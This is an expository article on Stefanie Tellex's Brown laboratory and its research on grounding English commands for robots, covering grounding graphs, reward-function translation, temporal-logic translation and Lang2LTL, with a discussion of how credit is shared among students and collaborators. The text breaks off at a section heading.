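# Stefanie Tellex's influence on language grounding for robots through students and collaborators

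## Tellex's laboratory, its people and the problem of language grounding

Stefanie Tellex, a computer scientist at Brown University, works on robots that follow requests in ordinary English. Tellex runs the university's Humans to Robots Laboratory. Its central research problem is language grounding, or connecting words to the objects, places, actions and goals they refer to in a robot's world. The laboratory aims to make working with a robot about as easy as working with another person, according to Brown CS News' *Stefanie Tellex Has Been Promoted To Associate Professor With Tenure* (2019). Students wrote much of the research with Tellex, often as first authors, and colleagues at Brown and elsewhere also contributed, so Tellex's influence on the field is hard to separate from theirs.

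Tellex worked with text before working with robots. In college they wrote a program that answered questions such as who shot Lincoln, mostly by counting which words appeared together, but they grew disillusioned with it, as Hutson recounts in *Hi, robot*. Deb Roy, with whom Tellex worked for their doctorate at the MIT Media Lab, told them that perception and action were missing. Tellex then took a postdoctoral post at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where Nicholas Roy and Seth Teller had robotic forklifts and wheelchairs and needed someone to work on communicating with them. Tellex moved to Brown in 2013 and became a full professor in July 2025 (Brown CS News, *Stefanie Tellex Has Been Promoted To Full Professor*, 2025).

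### One command in a changing room

Tellex (2020), in *Towards Complex Language in Partially Observed Environments*, explained the problem to a summer school using requests such as "get me a glass of water". To carry out this request, a robot has to work out which patch of its camera image is a glass, where water comes from, who "me" is and what would count as getting it. Gopalan (2019), in *Learning to Ground Natural Language Instructions to Plans*, a doctoral thesis that Tellex directed, distinguishes three difficulties in such commands. First, the robot does not know which object or task a word refers to, a difficulty that philosophers and roboticists call the symbol-grounding problem. Second, it may lack the concept altogether and have to learn what a cup is before anyone can attach the word "cup" to it. Third, it has to plan fast enough that the exchange still feels natural.

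The crudest solution is to store a list of movements for each sentence: drive forward three metres, turn left, extend the arm, close the gripper, and so on to the tap and back. This works only while the kitchen stays exactly as it was when the programmer wrote the list. If someone has moved the glass to the draining board, the gripper closes on air, and if someone has left a chair out, the robot drives into it. A longer list doesn't help much, because it still doesn't record what the movements are for.

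People phrase the same command in many ways, which makes language grounding harder. Tellex's group showed internet workers a short clip of a forklift loading a pallet onto a trailer and asked what they would say to get a person to do it. Tellex reports 50 or 100 answers, no two the same and very few wrong. A lookup table would therefore need an entry for every wording in every arrangement of the room.

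The alternative is to let language specify the goal and leave the movements to a program. The usual way to do this is with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a task with four parts. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot being at the sink and an empty glass being on the shelf. The actions are what the robot can do, such as move, grasp, fill and hand over. For each state and action, the model gives the chances of ending up in each next state, so grasping a wet glass might work nine times in ten and otherwise leave it on the shelf. The model is called "Markov" because these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Finally, a reward function scores states or actions. Here it could give 1 when the person first holds a full glass, which ends the task, and 0 everywhere else.

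A planner is a program that finds actions that achieve a given goal or earn the most reward. In an MDP it looks for a policy, which assigns an action to every state, and it prefers the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

E[ R(s₀) + d·R(s₁) + d²·R(s₂) + … ]

Here R is the reward function, s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the successive states, and d is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards worth less. With d at 0.95, delivering a glass of water scores about 0.36 after 20 steps and about 0.13 after 40, so the planner favours the shorter route without a separate instruction to hurry.

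If someone moves the glass, the starting state changes but the reward function stays the same. The planner computes a new route, so the person asking for water doesn't need to know where the glass is.

A robot rarely sees the whole state, though. In a real kitchen, for example, cupboard doors hide what is inside. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles this by having the robot assign probabilities to the possible states and update them from its sensors. In the 2020 talk, Tellex also included the person's mental state in the model, with a reward for doing what the person wants. The robot can't observe what the person wants directly, so it uses their words and gestures as evidence. Tellex admitted that POMDPs have a bad reputation because they are so hard to solve, but replied that robotics is hard too.

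### Generalized Grounding Graphs

Tellex's best-known early work predates the Brown laboratory and doesn't use a reward function. At MIT in 2011, Tellex, Kollar and colleagues introduced Generalized Grounding Graphs in *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*. The method turns the grammar of a command into a probabilistic model of what its parts refer to. The paper cites several earlier statistical systems, from 2009 and 2010, for following route directions, but those systems treated a command as a flat sequence. A flat model treats "the pallet beside the truck" as a single unit, so it cannot learn what "beside" means separately from what "truck" means.

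The new method begins with a parser, which splits the command into nested phrases. Each phrase gets a type: an object, a place, a path or an event (something the robot should do). Each also gets a grounding variable, whose possible values are things in the robot's map or movements it could make. A small trained classifier, or factor, then scores how well the words of the phrase fit a candidate grounding. Multiplying the factors gives the score of a complete interpretation:

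p(Φ | command, Γ) = (1/Z) · Ψ₁ · Ψ₂ · … · Ψₙ

Γ is a choice of grounding for every phrase, Φ is a set of true-or-false marks showing whether each phrase matches its grounding, each Ψ is a factor, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To interpret a command, the robot sets all the marks to "true" and searches for the Γ with the highest score.

For example, a warehouse might have one truck, with pallet A on its bed and pallet B on the floor. The phrase "the pallet on the truck" produces three factors, for "the pallet", "the truck" and "on". With invented numbers, the "pallet" factor might be 0.9 for both A and B, since both are pallets, and the "truck" factor 0.95 for the truck. The "on" factor applies to a pair of objects, and might be 0.8 for A and the truck but 0.05 for B and the truck. Multiplying the three factors gives a score of 0.68 for A and 0.04 for B.

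The researchers supplied geometric tests, such as whether one object supports another, and paired each test with each word in the training data, producing 147,274 yes-or-no features. From training, the model learned that support matters when the word is "on", so nobody had to write a definition of the word. Because the factor for "on" is separate from those for the nouns, the robot can reuse it in new commands.

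A command's meaning depends on its grammar as well as its words. In "Go to the pallet on the truck", the phrase "on the truck" identifies a pallet, while in "Put the pallet on the truck" it names a destination. The two commands produce graphs with different connections, and a flat model has no good way to represent that difference.

*Generalized Grounding Graphs* (2017), a later account of the same framework by Kollar, Tellex and colleagues, gives the fullest figures on how well it worked. They collected 285 commands from 45 people who had watched 22 videos of a simulated forklift, then trained the system on some of the videos and tested it on the others. The system chose actions for the test commands, a simulator turned them into new videos, and five people judged whether each video showed the forklift carrying out the command. When the parses were corrected by hand, the judges accepted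 the results for 47% of all test commands, compared with 28% when actions were picked at random and 91% for the original videos with their own commands.

So the model learned something, but it was far from reliable. The 28% also suggests that the forklift had so few options that a random choice looked right fairly often, and some of the 47% presumably had nothing to do with language. The model's confidence was informative. On the thirty commands it scored highest, the judges accepted 63%, or 54% with an automatic parser. Kollar and colleagues also ran the system on a real forklift and on a PR2, a two-armed household robot, though mostly with simpler commands. Some failures were due to a lack of data ("parallel" appeared only twice in the corpus). Others were due to the model itself, which in a separate test on route directions misread "don't go down the hallway" and had to backtrack.

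The other difficulty was the amount of computation needed to ground a verb such as "put". The system had to generate many possible action sequences and score each one against the words. In *A natural language planner interface for mobile manipulators* (2014), Howard, Tellex and Roy instead used the command to infer constraints (goal regions and forbidden states) and left a trajectory planner to find the movements. This method was more efficient and no less accurate, and it was already close to the arrangement in the kitchen example. In 2015 Tellex joined James MacGlashan, Michael Littman and others on a paper about translating English commands into reward functions.

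### Who did the work

Nakul Gopalan completed a doctorate under Tellex in 2019 and worked on nearly every line of the laboratory's language research. Dilip Arumugam, a bachelor's and then a master's student at Brown, names Littman as adviser and reports belonging to Tellex's laboratory at the same time. Eric Rosen had two doctoral advisers, Tellex and George Konidaris, while Thao Nguyen names only Tellex. Jason Xinyu Liu, one of a later group of students, led the laboratory's work on translating commands into logic with large language models.

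Among the senior colleagues at Brown, Littman researches reinforcement learning and Konidaris studies how robots can learn abstract representations for planning. Hadas Kress-Gazit, a senior colleague at Cornell University, works on controlling robots with formal logic.

The list in Humans To Robots Laboratory's *Publications* has 88 entries, and gives a rough measure of how closely each of them worked with Tellex:

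| Person | Role | Entries shared with Tellex | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakul Gopalan | Student | 17 | 2015–2023 |
| Eric Rosen | Student | 14 | 2017–2024 |
| Thao Nguyen | Student | 6 | 2019–2024 |
| Jason Xinyu Liu | Student | 6 | 2022–2026 |
| Dilip Arumugam | Student | 5 | 2015–2018 |
| George Konidaris | Colleague, Brown | 17 | 2017–2025 |
| Michael Littman | Colleague, Brown | 3 | 2015–2017 |
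| Hadas Kress-Gazit | Colleague, Cornell | 1 | 2020 |

These numbers count entries in the list, so Littman's three are only two pieces of work, since one planning paper appears in both a workshop and a conference version. The single entry with Kress-Gazit is a review article, "Robots That Use Language". Konidaris has by far the most entries among the colleagues, but only four of the 17 titles mention language, and many of the rest are about object search, virtual reality or manipulation. The list leaves out the 2014 paper with Howard and the 2017 account of Generalized Grounding Graphs, so the true numbers may be higher.

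### What would count as influence

A citation alone is weak evidence that an idea influenced anyone. For example, Tellex co-wrote a paper with Kollar and others that cites another of her papers, written with Arumugam and others, only as one of seven references to systems that need a ready-made list of symbols.

A comparison is better evidence of influence than a passing citation. A later team that runs the method as a baseline has had to get it working and evidently thought it worth beating, even if the team then discarded it. Reuse is stronger evidence still, because a new system that borrows the method, code or data depends on it for its results. Comparison and reuse together make up uptake. Who reuses the method also matters. Generalized Grounding Graphs had many extensions by 2017, including robots that asked questions when uncertain and one that followed recipes, but Kollar and colleagues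 present most of these as their own later work.

The strongest evidence of influence is a former student who builds a research programme on the idea, because that takes years of work and continues after the supervisor has stopped having a say in what the student does. Even this can mislead when the student had two supervisors, as Rosen did, or arrived with the idea.

Shared authorship makes all of this work hard to credit to one person. Tellex is the first author of the 2011 paper on Generalized Grounding Graphs, but a footnote credits Tellex, Kollar and Steven Dickerson equally. The 2017 account lists Kollar first, credits Kollar and Tellex equally in a footnote, and does not list Dickerson. Kollar's doctoral thesis under Nicholas Roy, *Learning to Understand Spatial Language for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation* (2011), covers the same subject. Even the order of names can vary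 within a single source, as MIT's library record for Howard and colleagues lists Tellex first, while the citation further down the same record starts with Howard.

Tellex has not claimed sole credit for the work. Referring to students and collaborators, the Humans To Robots Laboratory's post *Tenure!* calls Tellex's promotion "an accolade to them as much as it is to me". Author lists can omit people as well as make their individual contributions hard to tell apart. Littman appears on very few of the laboratory's papers, but advised Arumugam and was a reader of Gopalan's thesis, whose acknowledgements thank Littman for "stimulating inputs for a lot of my work".

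## Turning English commands into reward functions

The laboratory's work on reward functions began with *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2015), which Littman co-wrote. The system it describes learned to translate commands into reward functions and left a planner to choose the actions, as in the kitchen example. It learned from commands paired with demonstrations, so the people training it didn't need a technical background.

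### From a demonstration to a plan

The training took place in Cleanup World, a simulated floor plan in which a robot moves between coloured rooms and pushes chairs or blocks through doorways. The program represents each state as a list of objects and their attributes, a format Diuk, Cohen and Littman proposed in 2008 as the object-oriented MDP. A programmer supplies propositions, such as "this block is in this room". Each candidate reward function returns 1 when its proposition is true and 0 otherwise.

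The system first has to work out what a demonstration was for. It does this by inverse reinforcement learning, which is planning run backwards: it starts from someone's behaviour and estimates which reward function they were pursuing. Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions*, had already set out the calculation. For each candidate reward function R, the program works out a plan, and from it the probability π(a | s, R) that someone pursuing R would take action a in state s. Good actions get high probabilities, but mistakes remain possible. Then

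Pr(R | demonstration) ∝ Pr(R) · π(a₁ | s₁, R) · π(a₂ | s₂, R) · …

where Pr(R) is the probability of R before anyone saw the demonstration.

Suppose a demonstration ends with the robot and a chair both in the blue room. The goal may have been to move the chair, or the robot may have been going there anyway and the chair was in its way. Now suppose the robot began by taking four steps to get behind the chair. To use made-up numbers, a robot moving the chair might take each of those steps with probability 0.8, and a robot whose only goal was to reach the room might take each with probability 0.1. The four steps then favour the explanation that the goal was to move the chair by 8⁴, or about 4,000 to one.

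The next step trains a translation model. According to the notes with the released code, jmacglashan's *commandsToTasks*, each training example combines a command, a candidate task and a weight (the probability from the previous step). The model is IBM Model 2, an early statistical method for translating between human languages. It learns which words correspond to each other and in what positions. Here, a string of propositions replaces the second language. Given a new command, the system picks the reward function with the highest value of Pr(R) · Pr(command | R).

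The command "take the block to the blue room" becomes a reward function that rewards getting the block into whichever room is blue, with the specific room left blank. Researchers call this a lifted reward function. In one example, a robot and a block are in a red room, with a blue room (room 1) through a door to the east and a green room (room 2) through a door to the north. A lookup step fills the blank with room 1, and the planner has the robot go round to the west side of the block and push it east.

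In a second layout, the blue and green rooms are swapped. The translation is the same, but the lookup step now fills the blank with room 2, so the planner has the robot go to the south side of the block and push it north. A robot that repeated the first sequence of pushes would deliver the block to the green room. Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* that a system that had learned "room 1" as the meaning of "the blue room" would do the same.

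The lifted reward function doesn't mention movements either, so a second robot can use the same translation model with its own list of actions. MacGlashan and colleagues report that their model worked in new environments and on a robot whose actions differed from those in training. The code notes give an accuracy of about 85% on commands collected from internet workers, but the model had trained on those same commands, so its accuracy on new ones is probably lower.

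### Credit for the idea

Most of this method existed before Tellex joined the project. The 2012 paper came from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, where MacGlashan and Marie desJardins worked, and from Rutgers, where Littman was at the time. It already had the paired commands and demonstrations, the inferred rewards, the lifted reward functions and Cleanup World. Its only test used just six training sentences for two tasks, going to the green room and taking a star there.

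The 2012 model treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. It rated "Go to green room" as nearly 500 times more probable under the correct reward function than under the other. But for "Go with the star to green" it favoured the wrong function by about 25 to one and left the star behind, because it gave too much weight to the word "go".

In a 2014 Brown technical report, *Translating English to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues then presented a full model of tasks with two language models, and tested it on commands from a user study. One language model was evidently IBM Model 2, since *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, which replaces the demonstrations with a trainer's feedback, describes the 2014 work as using it. Tellex is not an author of the 2014 report, but all six of its authors reappear on the 2015 paper, followed by Tellex,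 Arumugam and Lei Yang.

The clearest addition in 2015 is the transfer to a robot with different actions. The three new authors may well have contributed that part, though an author list isn't enough to confirm it. The central idea came from MacGlashan, Littman, desJardins and their co-authors, and Tellex had more influence on what the laboratory did with it afterwards.

### Commands at different levels of detail

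People vary how much detail they put into an instruction. Arumugam and colleagues quote a forklift expert who told a trainee to "grab a pallet" and to "tilt back a little bit" within the same thirty seconds. A planner that works in tiny movements can handle both commands but will be slow on the first, while one that works only in whole tasks cannot represent the second. The researchers therefore built a system that infers both the reward function and the level of detail from a command, then plans at that level.

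The planning half uses abstract MDPs, which Gopalan, desJardins, Littman, MacGlashan, Tellex and others introduced in 2017. An abstract MDP is an ordinary MDP with an added function that maps each detailed state to a simpler one. The supplementary material by Gopalan, desJardins and colleagues (2017) describes hierarchies of these MDPs for Cleanup World and for Taxi, a standard test problem. Cleanup World has three levels. At the lowest, the robot moves one square north, south, east or west. The middle level has only rooms and doors, and the top level has only rooms.

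Planning runs from the top down. *A Framework for Hierarchical Probabilistic Planning and Learning*, a set of slides, illustrates this with a trip to the post office. A top-down planner saves time by first choosing among steps such as "go left on Main" and then working out the turns only for the steps it has chosen. A bottom-up planner tries out sequences of turns and keeps checking whether it has arrived.

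To get training data, Arumugam and colleagues showed online workers videos of ten tasks and asked for commands at one of the three levels. They kept 3,047 commands, of which 1,309 were at the lowest level. They then compared IBM Model 2 with three neural networks. One network ignored word order. The other two were recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, one with separate parameters for each level and one with a single shared set. They scored the models using cross-validation, which tests each model on commands left out of its training.

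| Model | Correct level | Correct reward function |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Model 2 | 79.9% | 27.3% |
| Network ignoring word order | 93.5% | 36.1% |
| Recurrent network, separate parameters | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| Recurrent network, shared parameters | 95.9% | 80.5% |

The gap between 36% and 80% shows how much word order matters. The level of the commands matters too, since a recurrent network trained only on top-level commands got 88% of those right but only 14% of the lowest-level ones.

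The comparison with the 2015 method is not entirely fair, because Arumugam and colleagues ran its translation model without the accompanying models of tasks and behaviour. They acknowledge that it did worse than in MacGlashan's own experiments. Every video also started from the same layout, so the 80% figure measures how well the network handled new wordings and is little evidence of how it would perform in new buildings.

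Some of the errors came from how workers worded the commands. The robot in the videos faced south. Most workers gave directions as on a map, but a few used "north" to mean the way the robot was facing. The network read 31% of the "north" commands as "south". Other workers saw the robot push a chair but didn't mention the chair, so their commands looked like instructions just to walk.

The researchers compared planning times using only the 2,634 commands that the network had interpreted correctly. In the original world of 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) states, the hierarchical planner was at least twice as fast as a strong ordinary planner on over half the commands, but slower on 23%, because setting up several small planning problems takes time. In an enlarged world of 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) states, it was at least eight times as fast on over half and a hundred times as fast on a quarter. It responded within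 a second on 90% of tasks in the larger world, while the ordinary planner took more than twenty seconds on half.

The hierarchy accounts for only part of this speedup. The fast version also used a rule of thumb based on straight-line grid distance, which suits small subtasks but not long composite ones. Without it, the hierarchical planner was still faster than the ordinary one, but by much less. On a real Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, the team replaced the four compass moves with driving and turning and left the upper levels of the hierarchy unchanged. The robot followed spoken commands with no noticeable delay once the speech had been transcribed.

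### Two follow-ups

Two of the laboratory's later systems addressed gaps in this one. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (Karamcheti, Williams and colleagues, 2017) handles commands such as "go up three spaces", which specify movements rather than a goal. Its networks choose between an action and a goal and predict the argument ("three", "green") separately, so they can handle combinations missing from training. On such combinations for actions, the earlier recurrent network scored 0% and the version with two fully separate networks scored 97%, although that version did slightly worse on goals. *Grounding Natural Language Instructions to Semantic Goal Representations for Abstraction and Generalization* (Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2017) later combined the two lines of work and extended the generalisation to goals. *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*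 (Williams, Rhee and colleagues, 2017) instead used a grammar to build rewards out of word meanings, learning from pictures of the world before and after a task. It could check a candidate reward without planning, by testing whether it was false before the task and true after. The parser sometimes learned the wrong reward because more than one could pass this test. For example, if a red chair stands in a red room, a robot beside the chair also satisfies "be in the red room". The 2018 version, *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions*, scored 0.82 on 23 behaviours by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and cut the computation during learning by orders of magnitude.

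### Uptake outside the laboratory

All of these systems, built within the group, reuse the 2015 work's test world and reward representation. The closest outside successor came from Google, where Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) also learned rewards from commands and demonstrations in *From Language to Goals*. They called the 2015 paper "perhaps most closely related" to their own. They argued, much as MacGlashan and colleagues had, that a reward carries over to a new building better than a learned set of movements does.

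They objected that the 2015 method needs people to design the symbols in its rewards by hand. They replaced these symbols with a neural network that takes a command and four low-resolution views of a simulated house, one in each direction, with every object already labelled by type. Training raises the reward for whatever the demonstrations do more often than the best policy under the network's current rewards, and lowers it for whatever they do less often. The team used 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts, including test houses not used in training. The commands came from a template ("go to X", "move X to Y"), so the language was simpler than what internet workers had typed for the Brown experiments.

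This is more than a passing citation, because the 2019 paper defines its contribution partly against the 2015 one. But Fu and colleagues did not adopt the earlier work. They used neither its code nor its data, and the two reward-learning methods they compared were their own and a network trained directly on the true rewards.

Other papers offer weaker evidence. *Mapping Instructions to Actions in 3D Environments with Visual Goal Prediction* (2018) lists the 2015 paper among its references. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) and *Leveraging Language for Accelerated Learning of Tool Manipulation* (2022) list both that paper and the one by Williams and colleagues. These references show that people studying language and rewards still knew of the work some years later, but not that anyone built on it.

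Since 2023, large language models (LLMs) have made it much more common to turn English commands into reward functions. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), an LLM writes the reward function as code and an optimiser finds the robot's movements in real time. Google Research calls these two parts the "Reward Translator" and the "Motion Controller", and describes the second as solving a Markov decision process (MDP). Text2Reward and Eureka, two other 2023 systems, also use an LLM to write the reward and then revise it over several rounds of feedback.

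The division of labour is the same as in 2015, but that doesn't show that these groups got it from MacGlashan, Littman or Tellex. The 2023 paper has a different motivation, which is that writing rewards by hand for reinforcement learning takes too much expertise. Its LLM can already process general English, so it doesn't need IBM Model 2 or a few thousand commands about coloured rooms. Google's engineers still have to list the available reward terms in the prompt, much as a programmer had to supply the propositions for Cleanup World.

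Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) also return to demonstrations in *Masked IRL*. They observe that a few demonstrations show a robot how to do a task but not which details matter, so they use an LLM and the user's words to identify those details. MIT AeroAstro reports that this took nearly five times less demonstration data. The method reverses the 2015 approach, which used demonstrations to learn what commands meant. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) address long tasks where people care how the robot does the job as well as whether it finishes. Both papers work on problems close to the Brown group's, but as with the 2023 systems, that similarity is not evidence of influence.

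### What a reward function cannot express

An ordinary reward function can capture the command "go to the blue room, but avoid going through the red hallway" with a large penalty for every square of the hallway, provided another route exists. Karamcheti and colleagues, who ended their 2017 paper with this example, thought no such function could capture it, but the obstacle was that their own rewards could express only a single goal. A command such as "visit the red room, then go to the blue room" is harder. When the robot is in the green room, its present state doesn't record whether it has already been to the red room, so the planner can't use a reward based on that state to determine where to go next.

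In 2021 David Abel, who had earlier co-written planning papers in Tellex's laboratory, proved with Littman and colleagues that for some tasks no reward function that ignores history will work. For example, suppose a robot patrols past two junctions, and its owner will accept left turns at both or right turns at both, but not a mixture. If such a reward function makes both acceptable patrols optimal, then left and right must both be optimal at each junction, which makes a mixed patrol optimal too.

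A designer can work around this by adding the last turn to the state, but must then anticipate what the robot will need to remember for every future command. The laboratory next turned to temporal logic, which lets the command itself specify what the robot must remember.

Arumugam did not continue the work on commands in his doctoral research at Stanford, where he worked with Benjamin Van Roy. Their 2021 paper *Deciding What to Learn* is about how an agent can settle for a good-enough goal when the best one would take too much information to learn. This is reinforcement learning without English commands, closer to Littman's field than to Tellex's. Karamcheti, Arumugam's co-first author in 2017, kept working on language and robots.

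## Turning commands into temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing conditions over time. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for reasoning about programs, and roboticists later adopted it for tasks whose steps must happen in a certain order. Its formulas start from propositions, statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is at the bank". LTL combines these with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and adds operators for time: F for "eventually", G for "always", X for "at the next step" and U for "until".

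### From a sentence to a state machine

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, use an example close to "go to the store, but only after visiting the bank". In LTL this becomes

F store ∧ (¬store U bank)

The part before the ∧ requires the robot to be at the store at some point. The part after it requires the robot to stay out of the store until it is at the bank, and to get to the bank eventually.

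A standard algorithm converts the formula into a state machine that records how much of the task the robot has done. This one has four states, of which "done" and "failed" are final:

| Current state | Robot is elsewhere | Robot reaches the bank | Robot reaches the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank not visited | No change | Bank visited | Failed |
| Bank visited | No change | No change | Done |

The planner then works with pairs of a map position and a machine state. Suppose a street has five squares, with the bank on square 1, the robot on square 3 and the store on square 4. That gives 20 pairs, and the planner earns a reward for reaching any pair that contains "done". One step east would take the robot into the store too early and produce the pair (square 4, failed). The planner therefore sends it two steps west to the bank, where the machine switches to "bank visited", and then three steps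 east to the store.

The robot crosses square 3 again on the way back, this time heading east. A history-free reward could not depend on whether the robot had already visited the bank, but here (square 3, bank not visited) and (square 3, bank visited) are different states, so an ordinary MDP planner can choose a different action for each.

### Kress-Gazit's earlier work

Hadas Kress-Gazit connected English, LTL and robot control about a decade before Tellex's laboratory did. Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications*, credit her with pioneering the area. In 2007, she, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas translated "structured English", a restricted set of sentence patterns, into formulas and then into robot motion. In 2010, she and two colleagues published LTLMoP, a toolkit for experimenting with language, temporal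 logic and robot control. "Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That" (2013), which she wrote with Vasumathi Raman and others, describes a system that handled impossible requests by finding the part of the formula that no plan could satisfy and showing the user which of their commands made the request impossible.

These systems relied on people to define what words meant in LTL. In the 2013 work, for example, a parser identified each verb's sense, but a person had written the formulas for each sense. By 2016, Kress-Gazit's group had also begun to learn from data, training a model on block-sorting instructions from online workers, but the model still produced structured English. Gopalan and Arumugam, who contributed equally to the 2018 paper, added a neural network that translated free-form commands directly into formulas, and a corpus about ten times larger.

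Kress-Gazit later joined Tellex, Gopalan and Cynthia Matuszek in writing a review of the field, *Robots That Use Language* (2020). It sorts methods into three overlapping groups, based on logic, on learning and on the interaction between person and robot, and describes the trade-offs of each. Logic-based systems can guarantee that a robot's behaviour satisfies a formula, but they work poorly for untrained users and need someone to define the vocabulary. Learned systems handle many more ways of phrasing a request but guarantee very little. The laboratory's work on LTL tries to get both benefits by learning the translation and leaving the rest to a planner.

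### A neural translator

To collect data, Gopalan and colleagues showed online workers pictures of Cleanup World with permitted routes in green and forbidden ones in red, and asked for a command that would produce the permitted behaviour. Workers also described short videos of a second test world, in which a robot watched a table and moved blocks into a bin. The team kept 501 commands for the first world and 345 for the second.

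The workers tended to say what the robot should do but not what it should avoid. Shown a robot avoiding the yellow room, many named only the rooms it went through. These commands were reasonable but didn't match the intended formula, so the researchers relabelled them by hand. They then added 356 commands from the laboratory's 2017 dataset and multiplied the examples by swapping colours, so that "move to the red room" also yielded blue, green and yellow versions. This produced 3,382 commands for Cleanup World and 745 for the table, but only 39 and 5 distinct formulas respectively.

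The translator was a pair of recurrent networks, one to read the command and one to produce the formula symbol by symbol. It translated about 95% of commands correctly in Cleanup World and 94% at the table. These figures mostly measure how well it translated new wordings of familiar formulas. When the researchers left entire formulas out of training, accuracy fell far enough that they called the problem an open challenge. The network sometimes produced invalid formulas for long commands, and in other cases it produced the right kind of formula but swapped the rooms, which would send the robot to the room it was supposed to avoid.

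The logic caused another failure. To use ordinary MDP planners, the team chose geometric LTL, a variant by Littman and others in which each operator, including "always", applies only for a random number of steps. A simulated robot told to bin everything except red blocks left the red ones alone at first, but picked one up after about five to ten blocks had appeared. Planning further ahead would have delayed the mistake but taken longer to compute.

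*Planning with State Abstractions for Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (Oh, Patel and colleagues, 2019) combined LTL with the laboratory's earlier hierarchies to reduce planning time. A robot could then plan over floors and rooms as well as single squares. The planner, AP-MDP, was faster than a non-hierarchical one on over 95% of tasks.

### Learning without formulas

Labelling commands with formulas is slow and requires people who know LTL. Patel, Pavlick and Tellex (2020), in *Grounding Language to Non-Markovian Tasks with No Supervision of Task Specifications*, trained a translation network on commands paired with routes instead. The network generates formulas for a command, and a program checks each formula by following the route and crossing off the parts of the formula that the route satisfies. The reward is 1 if the route satisfies the whole formula and 0 otherwise.

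They tested this on an existing set of simulated corridors and on maps of ten US cities, and it averaged 76.9% accuracy. In every city it reached the right destination more often than a network that predicted only the destination, and its routes were closer to the correct ones. In the corridors, where few commands specify an order, predicting only the destination worked better.

A route can also satisfy a formula that is too weak. Any route from the bank to the store satisfies "eventually the store", so that formula would earn the full reward even if the command had mentioned the bank. At MIT, Wang, Ross and colleagues addressed this problem in *Learning a natural-language to LTL executable semantic parser for grounded robotics* (2020). Their system gives a formula less credit if the demonstrated route would be an odd way of satisfying it, and the system must also be able to reconstruct the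 original sentence. It carried out around 80% of commands. They describe Patel and colleagues' method as the closest to theirs but did not build on it.

### Lang2LTL

The translators of 2018 and 2020 had to learn the names of places along with the logic, so a new city meant new training data. Liu and colleagues separated the two jobs in a system called Lang2LTL. For the command "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank", it works as follows:

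1. GPT-4, an LLM, picks out the phrases that refer to places: "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. A second model turns each phrase, and each entry in a map database, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system matches each phrase to the entry with the most similar numbers, here a Walmart and a Chase branch.
3. The system replaces the phrases with letters, giving "Go to A, but only after visiting B". A small language model trained for this step translates the sentence into F A ∧ (¬A U B).
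4. The system puts the places back, giving F walmart ∧ (¬walmart U chase), and passes the formula to the AP-MDP planner.

The sentence with letters is "lifted", in the same sense as the lifted reward functions of 2015. It contains no place names, so the translation model can learn from commands about any building or city. The team collected 1,156 commands covering 15 types of task, then rearranged the letters to expand these to 49,655 commands with 2,125 distinct formulas.

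Liu and colleagues also defined five ways in which a system might have to generalise, which earlier papers had tended to run together.

| What is new in the test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | Trained on "go to Chase", tested on "visit Chase" | The fine-tuned language models did best |
| The pairing of place and task | Trained on visiting Chase and avoiding Walmart, tested on visiting Walmart | The letters make this possible by design |
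| The place names | No training command mentions Walmart | 81.83% correct across 21 cities |
| The formula, within a familiar type of task | Trained on two visits in order, tested on three | Accuracy fell |
| The type of task | No training command involves avoiding a place | Accuracy fell furthest |

The fine-tuned models that did best on new wordings also lost the most accuracy on new formulas. Restricting output to grammatical formulas helped, but unseen formulas were still an unsolved problem five years after the 2018 paper.

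The city result also needs some care because the researchers made the test commands by inserting place descriptions written by GPT-4 into sentences from their own collection. On these commands, the system scored 98% both at finding the right phrases and at matching them to the right places, so most of the errors came from translating the logic. Lang2LTL got only 49% right on an older set of city commands, which online workers had typed for another of Tellex's projects. That project's own model got 46%. On the 2018 Cleanup World commands, Lang2LTL scored 78% without training on them, compared with 96% for the network that Gopalan and Arumugam had trained for that world.

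The team then ran Lang2LTL on Spot, a four-legged robot, in two indoor spaces with eight landmarks each. It correctly interpreted 52 commands, including 12 that were impossible to carry out, which the planner detected and rejected. Code as Policies, a system in which an LLM writes a program to control the robot, behaved acceptably on 23 of the 52 and did not detect the impossible ones. But the paper mentions failures by Lang2LTL without giving the number of commands tried. If the 52 are only its successes, the comparison favours Lang2LTL. Code as Policies also handled paraphrases better. If a map contains two Starbucks branches that fit the description equally well, Lang2LTL picks one at random.

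### Robots without a map, and robots with a safety check

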